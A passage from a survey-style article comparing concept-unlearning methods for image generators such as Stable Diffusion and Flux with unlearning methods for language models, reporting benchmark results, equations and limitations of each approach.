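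This matrix meets both requests exactly, but it also moves a neighbouring concept at $(0.8,0.6)$ that is on neither list. Before the edit this concept came out unchanged. Now it comes out as $(0.45,0.95)$, which is closer in direction to the replacement than to its own original position. The neighbour equals 0.35 times the target plus 0.75 times the preserved concept, and because the matrix is linear, the neighbour receives 0.35 of the target's change. In 768 dimensions there is more room to keep concepts apart, and the extra terms soften the edit, but an unlisted concept that overlaps with the target can still move with it.

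Unlearning a single object caused little disturbance. On the ten object classes from the ESD tests, a classifier still recognised the unlearned object in 2.6 per cent of UCE's pictures, against 12.6 per cent for ESD-u. Recognition of the other classes was 79.8 per cent, slightly above the original model's 78.2, although Gandikota and colleagues had listed no concepts to preserve. For churches, which ESD-u had often failed to remove, recognition fell to 8.4 per cent. UCE did less well than ESD-u on nudity, as one would expect of an edit confined to cross-attention. It reduced the number of pictures classified as nude by 49 per cent, against 64 per cent for ESD-u.

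With many targets, the result depends heavily on the list of preserved concepts. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, unlearned some and preserved the rest. With 100 unlearned, the FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original model's 14.49, but with 500 it was 72.40. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also unlearned 100 artists with UCE, but got an FID of 77.72. The most likely reason for the difference is that they preserved only 100 other artists, while Gandikota and colleagues preserved 900.

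A developer cannot list everything worth keeping, so the harder test is whether a method preserves concepts it was never given. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) withheld the names of the people and styles they would later check. They concluded that existing methods can preserve general subjects, but that preserving concepts closely related to the target, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama, remains unsolved.

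Several newer methods keep the least-squares idea but change where or how it applies. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), LocoEdit edits only the layers and attention heads most responsible for the target. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the calculation to produce a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds the edit from cross-attention outputs during denoising instead of from text vectors, because those outputs reflect how the denoiser uses a prompt. RECE adds a search for inputs that still produce the concept. Kim and Qi report that another method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

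### MACE

Lu and colleagues designed MACE for long lists of targets. It combines two closed-form edits with a LoRA add-on for each concept.

MACE first edits how the model handles the other words in the prompt, leaving the target's own word alone. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each word's vector takes in information from the words before it, so in "an airplane on a runway" the vector for "runway" also carries some information about the airplane. Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the one for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy using information from the other vectors. MACE therefore uses a least-squares edit like UCE's to give the surrounding words the keys and values they would have in a prompt about something generic, such as "sky".

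Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA for each target. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation model marks where the concept appears. Fifty training steps then reduce those regions' attention to the target's words. Most of this training uses the later, less noisy part of the denoising process. In the early steps, a portrait of Bill Clinton is only a vague face that could still become Bill Murray, so changes made at that stage would affect other people called Bill.

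Finally, MACE has to combine up to 100 add-ons. Averaging them makes them interfere with one another, so MACE solves for a single matrix $W^*$ that imitates each add-on on the prompts it was trained for:

$$\min_{W^*}\sum_i\sum_j\lVert W^*e_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)e_{ij}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k\lVert W^*p_k-W^{\text{old}}p_k\rVert^2$$

$W'$ is the matrix after the first edit, $\Delta W_i$ is the add-on for concept $i$, $e_{ij}$ are text vectors from that concept's prompts, and $p_k$ are text vectors to preserve.

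Lu and colleagues tested the parts separately by unlearning 100 celebrities and running a face recogniser on the pictures:

| Version | Unlearned celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit to surrounding words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| With LoRAs, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With LoRAs, combined by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
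| The same, trained mostly on later steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Averaging the add-ons unlearned the targets almost perfectly but also ruined most other faces. Combining them by least squares instead recovered about half of the loss, and the choice of denoising steps recovered most of the rest. Performance still declined as the number of targets rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could prevent MACE from scaling to thousands of targets. On the I2P prompts, MACE reduced nudity detections from 743 to 111, compared with 182 for UCE and 123 for ESD-u.

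A related method, CPE, trains a small gated module for each target and inserts it into the cross-attention layers, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. These modules remain separate parts of the model, whereas MACE produces an ordinary set of weights.

### Steering the image during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, leaves the model as it is and adds a term to classifier-free guidance. In the form that Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give, the combined prediction is

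$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]-\mu\odot\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

where $h$ is a description of unsafe content. The last bracket is the direction in which that description would push the image, and the system subtracts it. The factor $\mu$ is calculated separately for each number in the prediction ($\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication). It takes effect only where the user's prompt is already pushing the image towards the unsafe description, so a harmless prompt should be left mostly alone.

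Stronger steering makes pictures safer but also distorts them more. When Kil and colleagues went from the weakest to the strongest setting, the share of pictures from 142 adversarial nudity prompts that a vision-language model rated safe or only partly unsafe rose from 66.2 to 87.3 per cent. On ordinary captions, the FID relative to the original model's pictures rose from 11.09 to 18.46. They attribute the distortion to using one broad description for many kinds of content.

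SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja introduced in 2025, acts on the denoiser's internal activity instead of its predictions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many features, few of them active at once. (Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to check what an unlearned model still contains.) SAeUron looks for features that are much more active for the target than for other concepts and damps them whenever the model generates an image. If feature $i$ has activity $f_i$ and adds the direction $d_i$ to the model's internal state, multiplying its activity by $\gamma$ changes that state by

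$$(\gamma-1)\,f_i\,d_i$$

A $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 weakens the feature, and a negative $\gamma$ reverses it. When the feature is inactive, $f_i$ is zero and nothing changes. The method's precision therefore depends on how cleanly the autoencoder separates the target from everything else. For example, a feature that responds to bare skin in general would also be active for an image of a swimmer.

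Kil and colleagues' own method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, addresses the problem of the single broad description. The developer prepares a pack of examples divided into families, such as "naked body" and "sexual acts", and pairs each with a safe alternative, such as "clothed person". At each step the system measures how closely the direction of the user's prompt agrees with that of the unsafe concept. Once the agreement passes a threshold, steering stays on for the rest of the process. Attention maps then show which parts of the image match which family, and the system adds

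$$s\sum_f M_f\odot\left[d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\right]$$

to the prediction. $M_f$ marks the region assigned to family $f$, $s$ sets the strength, and the two directions are the changes that the safe and harmful descriptions would make. A region with a naked body is thus pushed towards a clothed one, while the rest of the picture receives little or no correction. Example pictures help to locate content that the prompt only hints at, but the steering itself uses text.

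The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful content with 60 I2P prompts each. The method's average safety rate was 73.6 per cent, compared with 35.0 for the unmodified model and 57.6 for the best competing method. Partly unsafe pictures counted as safe, so the share of entirely safe pictures was lower. The method's rate ranged from 98.3 per cent for sexual content to 46.7 for illegal activity. The model that rated the pictures agreed with human judgements 82.6 per cent of the time overall but only 70 per cent of the time on harassment.

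Steering is convenient for a company that runs its own service, because the company can suppress another concept or adjust the steering strength without changing the model's weights. But like the safety filter, steering gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can switch it off. Chatthee and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that add detachable modules, which users can remove.

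### Combining steering with unlearning

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could prevent unsafe images that a model can still produce after unlearning. They added either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE to models unlearned with DUO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. SAFREE moves the prompt's vectors away from those of a list of unsafe words.

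For nudity, combining unlearning with steering usually brought little or no benefit. At one setting, DUO alone blocked 71.6 per cent of adversarial prompts. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion left the figure unchanged, and adding SAFREE lowered it to 68.4 per cent. The reason is that this kind of steering finds the direction to avoid by comparing the model's predictions with and without unsafe words. Unlearning has taught the model to ignore those words, so the difference between the predictions no longer points towards the unwanted content.

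However, the model could still produce that content. Shin and colleagues found a numerical representation of nudity to which the unlearned model still responded, and used it in Safe Latent Diffusion instead of the words. At the same setting, the combination blocked 98.9 per cent of the prompts, though the pictures also became less similar to the original model's. Unlearning had broken the link between the words and the concept here, but left much of the concept in the model.

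The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results. On violence, the most lightly unlearned model blocked 18.7 per cent of prompts by itself and 58.0 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion, presumably because it still responded to the unsafe words. Shin and colleagues also tested only DUO. The conflict could be worse with ESD, which trains the model so that the target's name steers the image away from the target. Subtracting that direction would push the image back towards the target.

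### Why Flux needed different tools

Many newer image generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, are rectified-flow transformers. They still turn noise into an image, but they learn to predict the velocity, $\epsilon-z_0$, along a straight line between each image and a sample of noise, instead of the noise alone. Developers can easily accommodate this part of the change by replacing noise predictions with velocity predictions in a loss such as ESD's.

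Flux's architecture is a bigger obstacle. UCE and MACE were designed to edit the matrices through which text enters cross-attention, and Flux has no exact equivalent because it has no separate cross-attention layers. It puts text and image tokens into one sequence, where every token can attend to every other. Some blocks still have separate matrices for text, but text and image keep changing each other from one block to the next, so an edit in one block may not control the text's effect in later blocks.

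Flux also uses T5, a text encoder built to represent whole sentences. Some unlearning methods choose substitutes or related concepts by comparing word vectors, and T5's vectors work poorly for this. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closest words to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times larger than CLIP's, so searching through possible inputs takes much more computation.

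Two attempts to use UCE on Flux show the difficulty. Fan and colleagues (not the group behind SalUn) found that it reduced nudity detections on I2P from 605 to 173 but raised the FID from 21.32 to 30.71. By contrast, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that UCE reduced the share of I2P pictures with nudity only from 4.49 to 3.27 per cent and did not reduce how well pictures matched ordinary captions. The two groups used different measures, but the results probably also depend on how each adapted UCE to a network it was not designed for.

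### EraseAnything++

EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA on the layers that project text into Flux's shared attention. Its unlearning loss combines the velocity version of ESD with a penalty on the attention given to the target's words. Setting that attention to zero also removed the concept from pictures, but a small misspelling brought it back. The researchers therefore shuffled the words of each prompt during training so that the model could not rely on their position.

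To protect other concepts, the method uses a language model to generate unrelated ones during training, so it doesn't need T5's word vectors. One loss keeps the image generator's predictions for retained concepts unchanged. Another is meant to make its attention to the target concept resemble its attention to unrelated concepts and differ from its attention to a synonym of the target.

Unlearning and retention often pull the weights in opposite directions. The methods in the previous section typically handle this with a fixed weight $\lambda$ on the retention loss, whereas EraseAnything++ adjusts it after every step:

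$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(\Delta-\kappa)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the latest rise in the retention loss divided by the learning rate, $\kappa$ is the rise that the developer tolerates, and $\rho$ controls how fast $\lambda$ adjusts. If $\Delta$ exceeds $\kappa$, $\lambda$ grows and the next steps protect other concepts more strongly. Otherwise $\lambda$ shrinks and unlearning is less constrained.

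On the I2P prompts, EraseAnything++ reduced nudity detections from 605 to 182, with an FID of 21.67 against 21.32 for the original. UCE's count was slightly lower, but its pictures were much worse. The previous version, EraseAnything, had already cut detections to 199 with an FID of 21.75, so the new balancing method brought only a modest improvement on still images. In Fan and colleagues' own figures, EraseAnything++ had the lowest attack success on only one of the four adversarial benchmarks, although they write that it had the lowest on all four. The attacks succeeded between 22.9 and 86.2 per cent of the time.

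Flux can also draw several characters in one scene, which older models rarely manage. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) tested scenes with two unwanted characters and measured an erasure success rate of 0.04 for EraseAnything, 0.29 for a version of MACE adapted to Flux, and 0.55 for their own method, Mosaic. Success at erasing one concept at a time therefore doesn't reliably predict success when several appear together. Mosaic trains one add-on per character, finds where in the picture each add-on changes the model's prediction, and applies it only there.

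### HiRM

Lee and colleagues' method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder, which Flux uses alongside T5, and leaves the denoiser unchanged. Earlier research had traced visual attributes such as style to that block. But the block's output is a loose collection of features that many concepts share, and the full meaning of a prompt forms only in later blocks. When Lee and colleagues pushed the first block's output for nudity in random directions, pictures of ordinary subjects deteriorated badly.

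HiRM therefore changes the weights of the first block but measures the result at the last one:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t^{(L)}-k\,r_t\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output for word position $t$ in a prompt about the target, $r_t$ is the direction that output should take instead, and $k$ sets the strength. The direction can be random, which is an idea taken from language-model unlearning. It can also come from a broader concept, such as "painting" when the target is Van Gogh.

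On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version with meaningful directions kept the target style out of 96.2 per cent of pictures, while a classifier still recognised other styles in 92.7 per cent. It also lowered the share of pictures with nudity generated from I2P prompts from 17.8 to 0.66 per cent. Training needed 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16.3 for ESD.

Flux uses the same kind of CLIP encoder, so Lee and colleagues could insert the edited one without training on Flux. The version with random directions reduced nudity on I2P only from 4.49 to 3.23 per cent, though pictures matched ordinary captions as well as before. The effect is probably weaker because T5, which HiRM leaves unedited, still passes on the full prompt. HiRM was more useful when added to EraseAnything, which alone left nudity in 2.64 per cent of the I2P pictures. Adding HiRM lowered this to 1.57 per cent. On one set of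 adversarial prompts, the combination reduced the attack success rate from 29.5 to 3.2 per cent.

HiRM's text encoder is easy to insert and to replace, so the method offers little protection by itself in an open-weight model. Lee and colleagues intend it for systems that a provider or platform controls.

### Video

In a video generator, unlearning has to last for the whole clip, because a concept that is absent at the start can appear later. These generators have attention layers that connect frames to keep movement consistent. Fan and colleagues extended EraseAnything++ to Open-Sora, an open video generator with an architecture similar to Flux's. They first apply the image losses to the opening frame, then train the layers that connect frames so that the change carries through the rest of the clip.

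On detailed prompts describing nudity, the share of frames with nudity fell from 58.6 to 17.3 per cent, compared with 19.7 per cent for T2VUnlearning, an earlier method. On a set of short adversarial prompts, T2VUnlearning did slightly better, with 7.0 per cent against 8.0. Of the clips that were clean for the first tenth of their length, 7.2 per cent showed nudity later, compared with 23.6 per cent when the researchers left out the training across frames.

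A video method can also appear successful by removing movement from the clips. VideoEraser reduced nudity to 21.5 per cent of frames, but the share of clips with real movement fell from 57.6 to 19.4 per cent. Many of its clips were almost still, which is why they scored very well on smoothness. With EraseAnything++, 55.8 per cent of clips still had real movement.

EraseAnything++ was less effective outside nudity. On a broader set of harmful video prompts, it reduced the toxicity score assigned by GPT-4o from 88.6 to 23.9 for pornography, but only from 77.1 to 36.9 for violence and from 53.8 to 38.5 for terrorism.

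## How image and language-model unlearning are related

Several of the methods in the previous two sections are closely related to methods for unlearning in language models. The mathematics is often similar, but researchers in the two fields usually try to make models unlearn different things and test the results differently.

### Targets, tests and harms

Unlearning in an image generator targets something visible, such as an object, a style or nudity. In a language model, it may target a fact about a private person, a passage from a copyrighted book, or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A sexual picture of a real person is harmful in itself, so running a detector on generated pictures comes fairly close to measuring the harm. Hazardous text does most of its harm when somebody acts on it, but testing directly whether an answer would help with an attack is slow and dangerous,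 so researchers measure related knowledge instead.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, offer a definition that covers both kinds of model. In the original form of machine unlearning, the data to forget are a list of training examples. For a generative model, Liu and colleagues define them as any undesired outputs, whatever prompt leads to them and whether or not they were in the training data. They then set three goals. The model should not produce the listed outputs (accuracy), it should respond as before to everything else (locality), and the unlearning should extend to similar outputs that nobody listed (generalizability). Both fields pursue these goals, but with different data and measurements:

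| | Image generators | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical target | An object, style, person or kind of picture | A fact, a memorised text or hazardous knowledge |
| Data that define it | A name, prompts or example pictures | Question-and-answer pairs, books, articles or scientific papers |
| Test of unlearning | A classifier or detector examines pictures | The model answers questions, or researchers measure how probable it finds the original text |
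| Test of damage | Image quality, match with captions, other concepts | General knowledge, conversation, fluency |

In both fields, the data used for unlearning rarely cover everything the model should forget. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) notes that most language-model methods depend on a prepared set of examples and have trouble with harmful requests worded differently from those examples. *SafeRedir* (2026) finds a similar weakness in image methods, many of which rely on keywords. *Exclusive Unlearning* addresses the problem by specifying only what the model should retain and making it forget everything else. Doing this for a general-purpose image generator would require specifying almost anything a user might want it to draw.

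### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

According to *K-Bench* (2026), three benchmarks dominate the evaluation of language-model unlearning. One of them, TOFU, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some, typically 1, 5 or 10 per cent. They can also train a comparison model without any data on those authors, which makes TOFU a fairly faithful test of unlearning in the original sense. Its main score compares the probability each model assigns to the true answers relative to other answers. The unlearned model should match the comparison model, so it can also fail by making the true answers too improbable.

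MUSE tests unlearning on books and news articles. It checks whether the unlearned model can still reproduce passages or answer questions about their content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in its training data. It also measures the model's general usefulness and how well the method handles larger or repeated unlearning requests.

The third benchmark, WMDP, is the closest to concept unlearning in image generators. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, at a cost of more than $200,000. Later versions have 3,668 questions. The questions cover knowledge that is related to hazardous information or leads up to it, and leave out the most dangerous material because publishing it would help attackers. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant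 knowledge should score about 25 per cent.

WMDP has no list of training examples to delete and no retrained model for comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", therefore classifies it as a test of whether a capability has been suppressed. The same is true of most tests for nudity in image generators. To check whether their public questions were a reasonable substitute for more dangerous ones, Li and colleagues also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

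All three benchmarks can make unlearning look more complete than it is. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) warns that TOFU tests models on the same questions used in training, which may inflate scores, and adds paraphrased versions of those questions. *K-Bench* criticizes the benchmarks for examining only one kind of model output.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent works as it does in image generators. The developer takes a text $y$ that the model should forget and the question or context $x$ before it, and trains the model to lower the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested this on the TOFU benchmark and observed what they call catastrophic collapse. Unlearning improved briefly, then both unlearning and general usefulness fell sharply, and the model began to write gibberish. They attribute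 the collapse to a loss that has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the probability down at full strength even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), starts from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method behind DUO. NPO treats the text to forget as the worse answer in a pair and leaves out the better one. If $r$ is the new model's probability for that text divided by the original model's, the loss is

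$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The gradient of this loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start of training $r=1$, so $w=1$ and NPO is identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so the updates weaken as the model forgets. If $\beta$ is close to zero, the weight hardly changes and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

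Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, versions of NPO gave reasonable results even when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. The best results also needed a retention loss on the remaining data, so NPO's weakening updates don't protect everything else on their own.

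### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, acts on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li and colleagues introduced it with WMDP, at first in a different form called CUT. CUT compared the model's internal state after a prompt calling it a novice in some hazardous field with its state after a prompt calling it an expert. It then trained the model so that hazardous text moved its internal state in the novice's direction. RMU replaces that direction with a random one. In the notation of the earlier sections, its loss is

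$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-k\,u\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta^*}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the internal state at a chosen layer, $x_f$ is hazardous text, $x_r$ is harmless text, $u$ is a random vector and $k$ sets its length. This is the same combination of unlearning and retention as in the retraining methods for image generators, except that the target is a meaningless internal state and not a noise prediction.

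*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives an example of why this interferes with recall. Suppose a model has learned that an author's father was a florist and her mother a game developer. If RMU moves the internal states for both facts to the same point, the later layers can no longer distinguish the parents. The random vector must stay the same throughout training. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a variant of RMU with a fixed vector lowered the WMDP score of Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, from 54.4 to 26.5 per cent. Choosing a new vector at every step failed because successive updates pulled the model in conflicting directions.

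CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's biosecurity score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9, both close to chance. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Unlearning one dog breed similarly damaged an image generator's images of other dogs. In both cases, an average over many subjects hides most of the damage.

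A score near 25 per cent also does not show that the model has lost the knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of these methods' effect to noise that enters the model's internal activity when the model detects a hazardous context. The paper also lists poor resistance to adversarial fine-tuning as the main limitation of this approach.

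### Recent results

Some benchmark scores are now close to their limits. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that a model almost completely forgot 5 per cent of TOFU's fictional authors but stayed accurate on the other fictional authors, real authors and general facts.

Shkabrii and colleagues used a stricter test that does not depend on the model's answers. They added random noise to some training examples, unlearned those examples, and checked whether the noise still correlated with the model's gradients. Of the methods they tested, only their own, PINT, made the noise undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. PINT reduces the statistical dependence between the model's internal state and the next word in the text being unlearned. Unlike RMU, it does not force all the internal states to one point, so the model can still give different (wrong) occupations for the two parents.

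PINT also had the best average trade-off between forgetting and usefulness across eight settings, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Shkabrii and colleagues compared each method at many strengths, because the method that looks best can change with the strength chosen. The same caution applies to image generators, because ESD's results also depend heavily on its strength.

### From fact editing to UCE

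The best-documented link between the fields underlies the closed-form edits. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) presents evidence that a language model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, through a localised computation in its middle layers. The paper also introduces ROME, which changes the fact by editing the weights there. A later method, MEMIT, can edit many facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, both methods try to store new facts while preserving existing ones. ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT uses least squares to find the best compromise.

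Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied this kind of editing to Stable Diffusion. Their method, TIME, can make "a pack of roses" produce blue roses by changing the same cross-attention matrices that UCE edits. Its loss has the same first term as UCE's, followed by a general penalty on changing the matrix:

$$\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

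They also took their three tests from language-model editing. The edit worked in 88.1 per cent of pictures from the edited prompts and 69.0 per cent of those from related prompts. The share of pictures with the expected attribute fell from 90.1 to 68.3 per cent for neighbouring prompts that should not change, so a general penalty evidently did not protect neighbouring concepts very well.

UCE replaces the penalty with a list of concepts to preserve. Gandikota and colleagues show that its formula becomes TIME's if the preserved vectors are the axes of the text space, and MEMIT's if one solves for the change in the matrix instead of the new matrix. The link to language models is therefore mathematical as well as historical. But the idea did not come only from language models. Gandikota and colleagues also cite an earlier closed-form method for changing the rules inside a generative image model,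 and Orgad and colleagues name editing work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

### From ESD to ELM

Researchers have also applied an idea from image generators to language models. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) wrote that ESD and classifier-free guidance inspired their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Rohit Gandikota and David Bau worked on both ESD and ELM.

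ESD makes an image less likely the better it fits the target concept. ELM does the same for text, but compares two descriptions of the writer. One prompt, $c_-$, presents the text as the work of an expert in the hazardous subject, and the other, $c_+$, as the work of a novice. The new probability of a text $X$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(X)\propto P_{\theta^*}(X)\left(\frac{P_{\theta^*}(X\mid c_+)}{P_{\theta^*}(X\mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

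Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. With the expert prompt their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent, and with the novice prompt 20 and 80. At $\eta=1$, the first word gets a weight of $0.5\times0.2/0.8=0.125$ and the second $0.5\times0.8/0.2=2$. After rescaling, the first word's probability falls from 50 per cent to about 6. If $c_+$ were an empty prompt, the formula would be the same as ESD's.

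ELM then trains a LoRA in the early layers to match these probabilities, with a retention loss on other text. Unlike ESD, which needs only the target's name, ELM needs passages about the target (5,000 for biosecurity). CUT also contrasts novice and expert, but in the model's internal states, so ELM resembles earlier work on both image and language-model unlearning.

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU on several models. The last column gives the perplexity of the unlearned models' text about the target, as measured by another language model. Perplexity is lower when that model assigns the text a higher probability, which usually means the text is more fluent.

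| Model and method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

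On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU unlearned about equally well, and ELM's text was much more fluent. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM unlearned far more and did less damage to general knowledge, but its text had higher perplexity than RMU's. The paper's claim that ELM is more fluent than RMU therefore does not hold for every model. Perplexity is also not an entirely reliable measure of fluency, because repetitive text can have low perplexity.

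### Other links

Park and colleagues derived DUO's loss from Diffusion-DPO, an existing version of DPO for image generators. They described their work as the first to apply preference optimisation to unlearning, but NPO had appeared about three months earlier. The main difference is that DUO, unlike NPO, keeps DPO's preferred answer, which here is the safe picture. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies preference-based unlearning to faster image generators and cites both DUO and DPO.

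The direction of influence is less clear for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 that used them to change the features linked to knowledge a language model should forget. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applies the same idea to WMDP's biosecurity questions, partly because RMU's changes to the weights are hard to interpret. SAeUron, also from 2025, damps features in an image generator. The language-model work came first, but sparse autoencoders are a general tool for studying neural networks, so the order of publication does not prove that the image work borrowed from it. The influence on HiRM is clearer, since its random directions came from language-model unlearning.

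Several other methods have versions in both fields. Barez and colleagues describe how task vectors can be subtracted from a language model's weights, as in Stable Diffusion. They also describe an attempt to unlearn the Harry Potter books by replacing the names in them with generic ones and training on the altered text. Concept Ablation similarly makes a request for Grumpy Cat produce an ordinary cat.

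SalUn connects image generation with image classification, not with language models. In 2023, Fan and colleagues noted that earlier papers had called the task "concept erasing" and had not treated it as machine unlearning. When they applied unlearning methods designed for classifiers to a small image generator, the methods either damaged its images of other classes or failed to remove the target class. A generator retrained without pictures of aeroplanes drew unrelated things when asked for an aeroplane, and its other pictures remained good. Retraining for such a comparison is practical for a small generator with labelled data but rarely for Stable Diffusion.

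### One field or two?

Liu and colleagues treat image and language models as branches of one field and sort methods for both into the same categories. This was unusual at the time. Of the six earlier surveys in their comparison, five covered language models but only one covered image generators. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also cites work on both, while the survey by Kim and Qi covers only text-to-image models.

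Experiments usually compare unlearning methods within one kind of model. Park and colleagues compared DUO with ESD, UCE and another image method. *SafeRedir* and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* also use image methods as baselines, while the tests of ELM compared it with language-model methods. This is partly unavoidable, because a method that edits cross-attention cannot run on a language model without cross-attention, and a nudity detector cannot score answers to a multiple-choice test.

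Image and language-model unlearning share methods much more than evidence. RMU's good results on WMDP are a reason to try random directions in an image generator, but they do not show that the idea will work there. Results do not even transfer reliably between language models, since RMU was much less effective on Llama3-8B-Instruct than on Zephyr-7B.

### Dual use in text and pictures

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning is better suited to removing identifiable personal data than to controlling what a model can do. A major obstacle is dual use, where the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. For example, details of a software vulnerability help both the people who fix it and those who exploit it. Harmful abilities can also arise from combinations of harmless knowledge, as in the earlier chemistry curriculum example.

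Li and colleagues tried to limit this problem by concentrating on offensive knowledge. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry, because they were unsure the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also suggested that a provider could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists.

Image generators have a similar problem. A nude figure may be meant for an anatomy textbook, a museum catalogue or a harassment campaign, and the figure alone does not show which. But a provider can more easily accept losing the legitimate uses of nudity in images. A service for a general audience can do without them, and the provider could give medical illustrators access to a different model. A language model that knows nothing about computer security is less useful to the people who defend against attacks.

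Combinations of concepts are harder to deal with. A generator that can draw nude figures and recognisable real people may be able to combine them into a sexual picture of someone who never consented. Unlearning nudity would address this but would also remove legitimate nudes, while unlearning individual people would require a list of everyone who needs protection. A fake news photograph is harder still, because a politician, a police officer and handcuffs are all acceptable subjects, which leaves concept unlearning with no obvious target. The harm depends on whether viewers believe the picture, much as the harm from hazardous text depends on what readers do with it.

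Barez and colleagues also warn that unlearning can create blind spots. A language model that no longer recognises a security vulnerability may fail to avoid it when writing code. Image generators can have a similar problem when another safeguard depends on the unlearned concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, usually added little protection against nudity in models already unlearned with DUO.

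## Evidence from ordinary prompts

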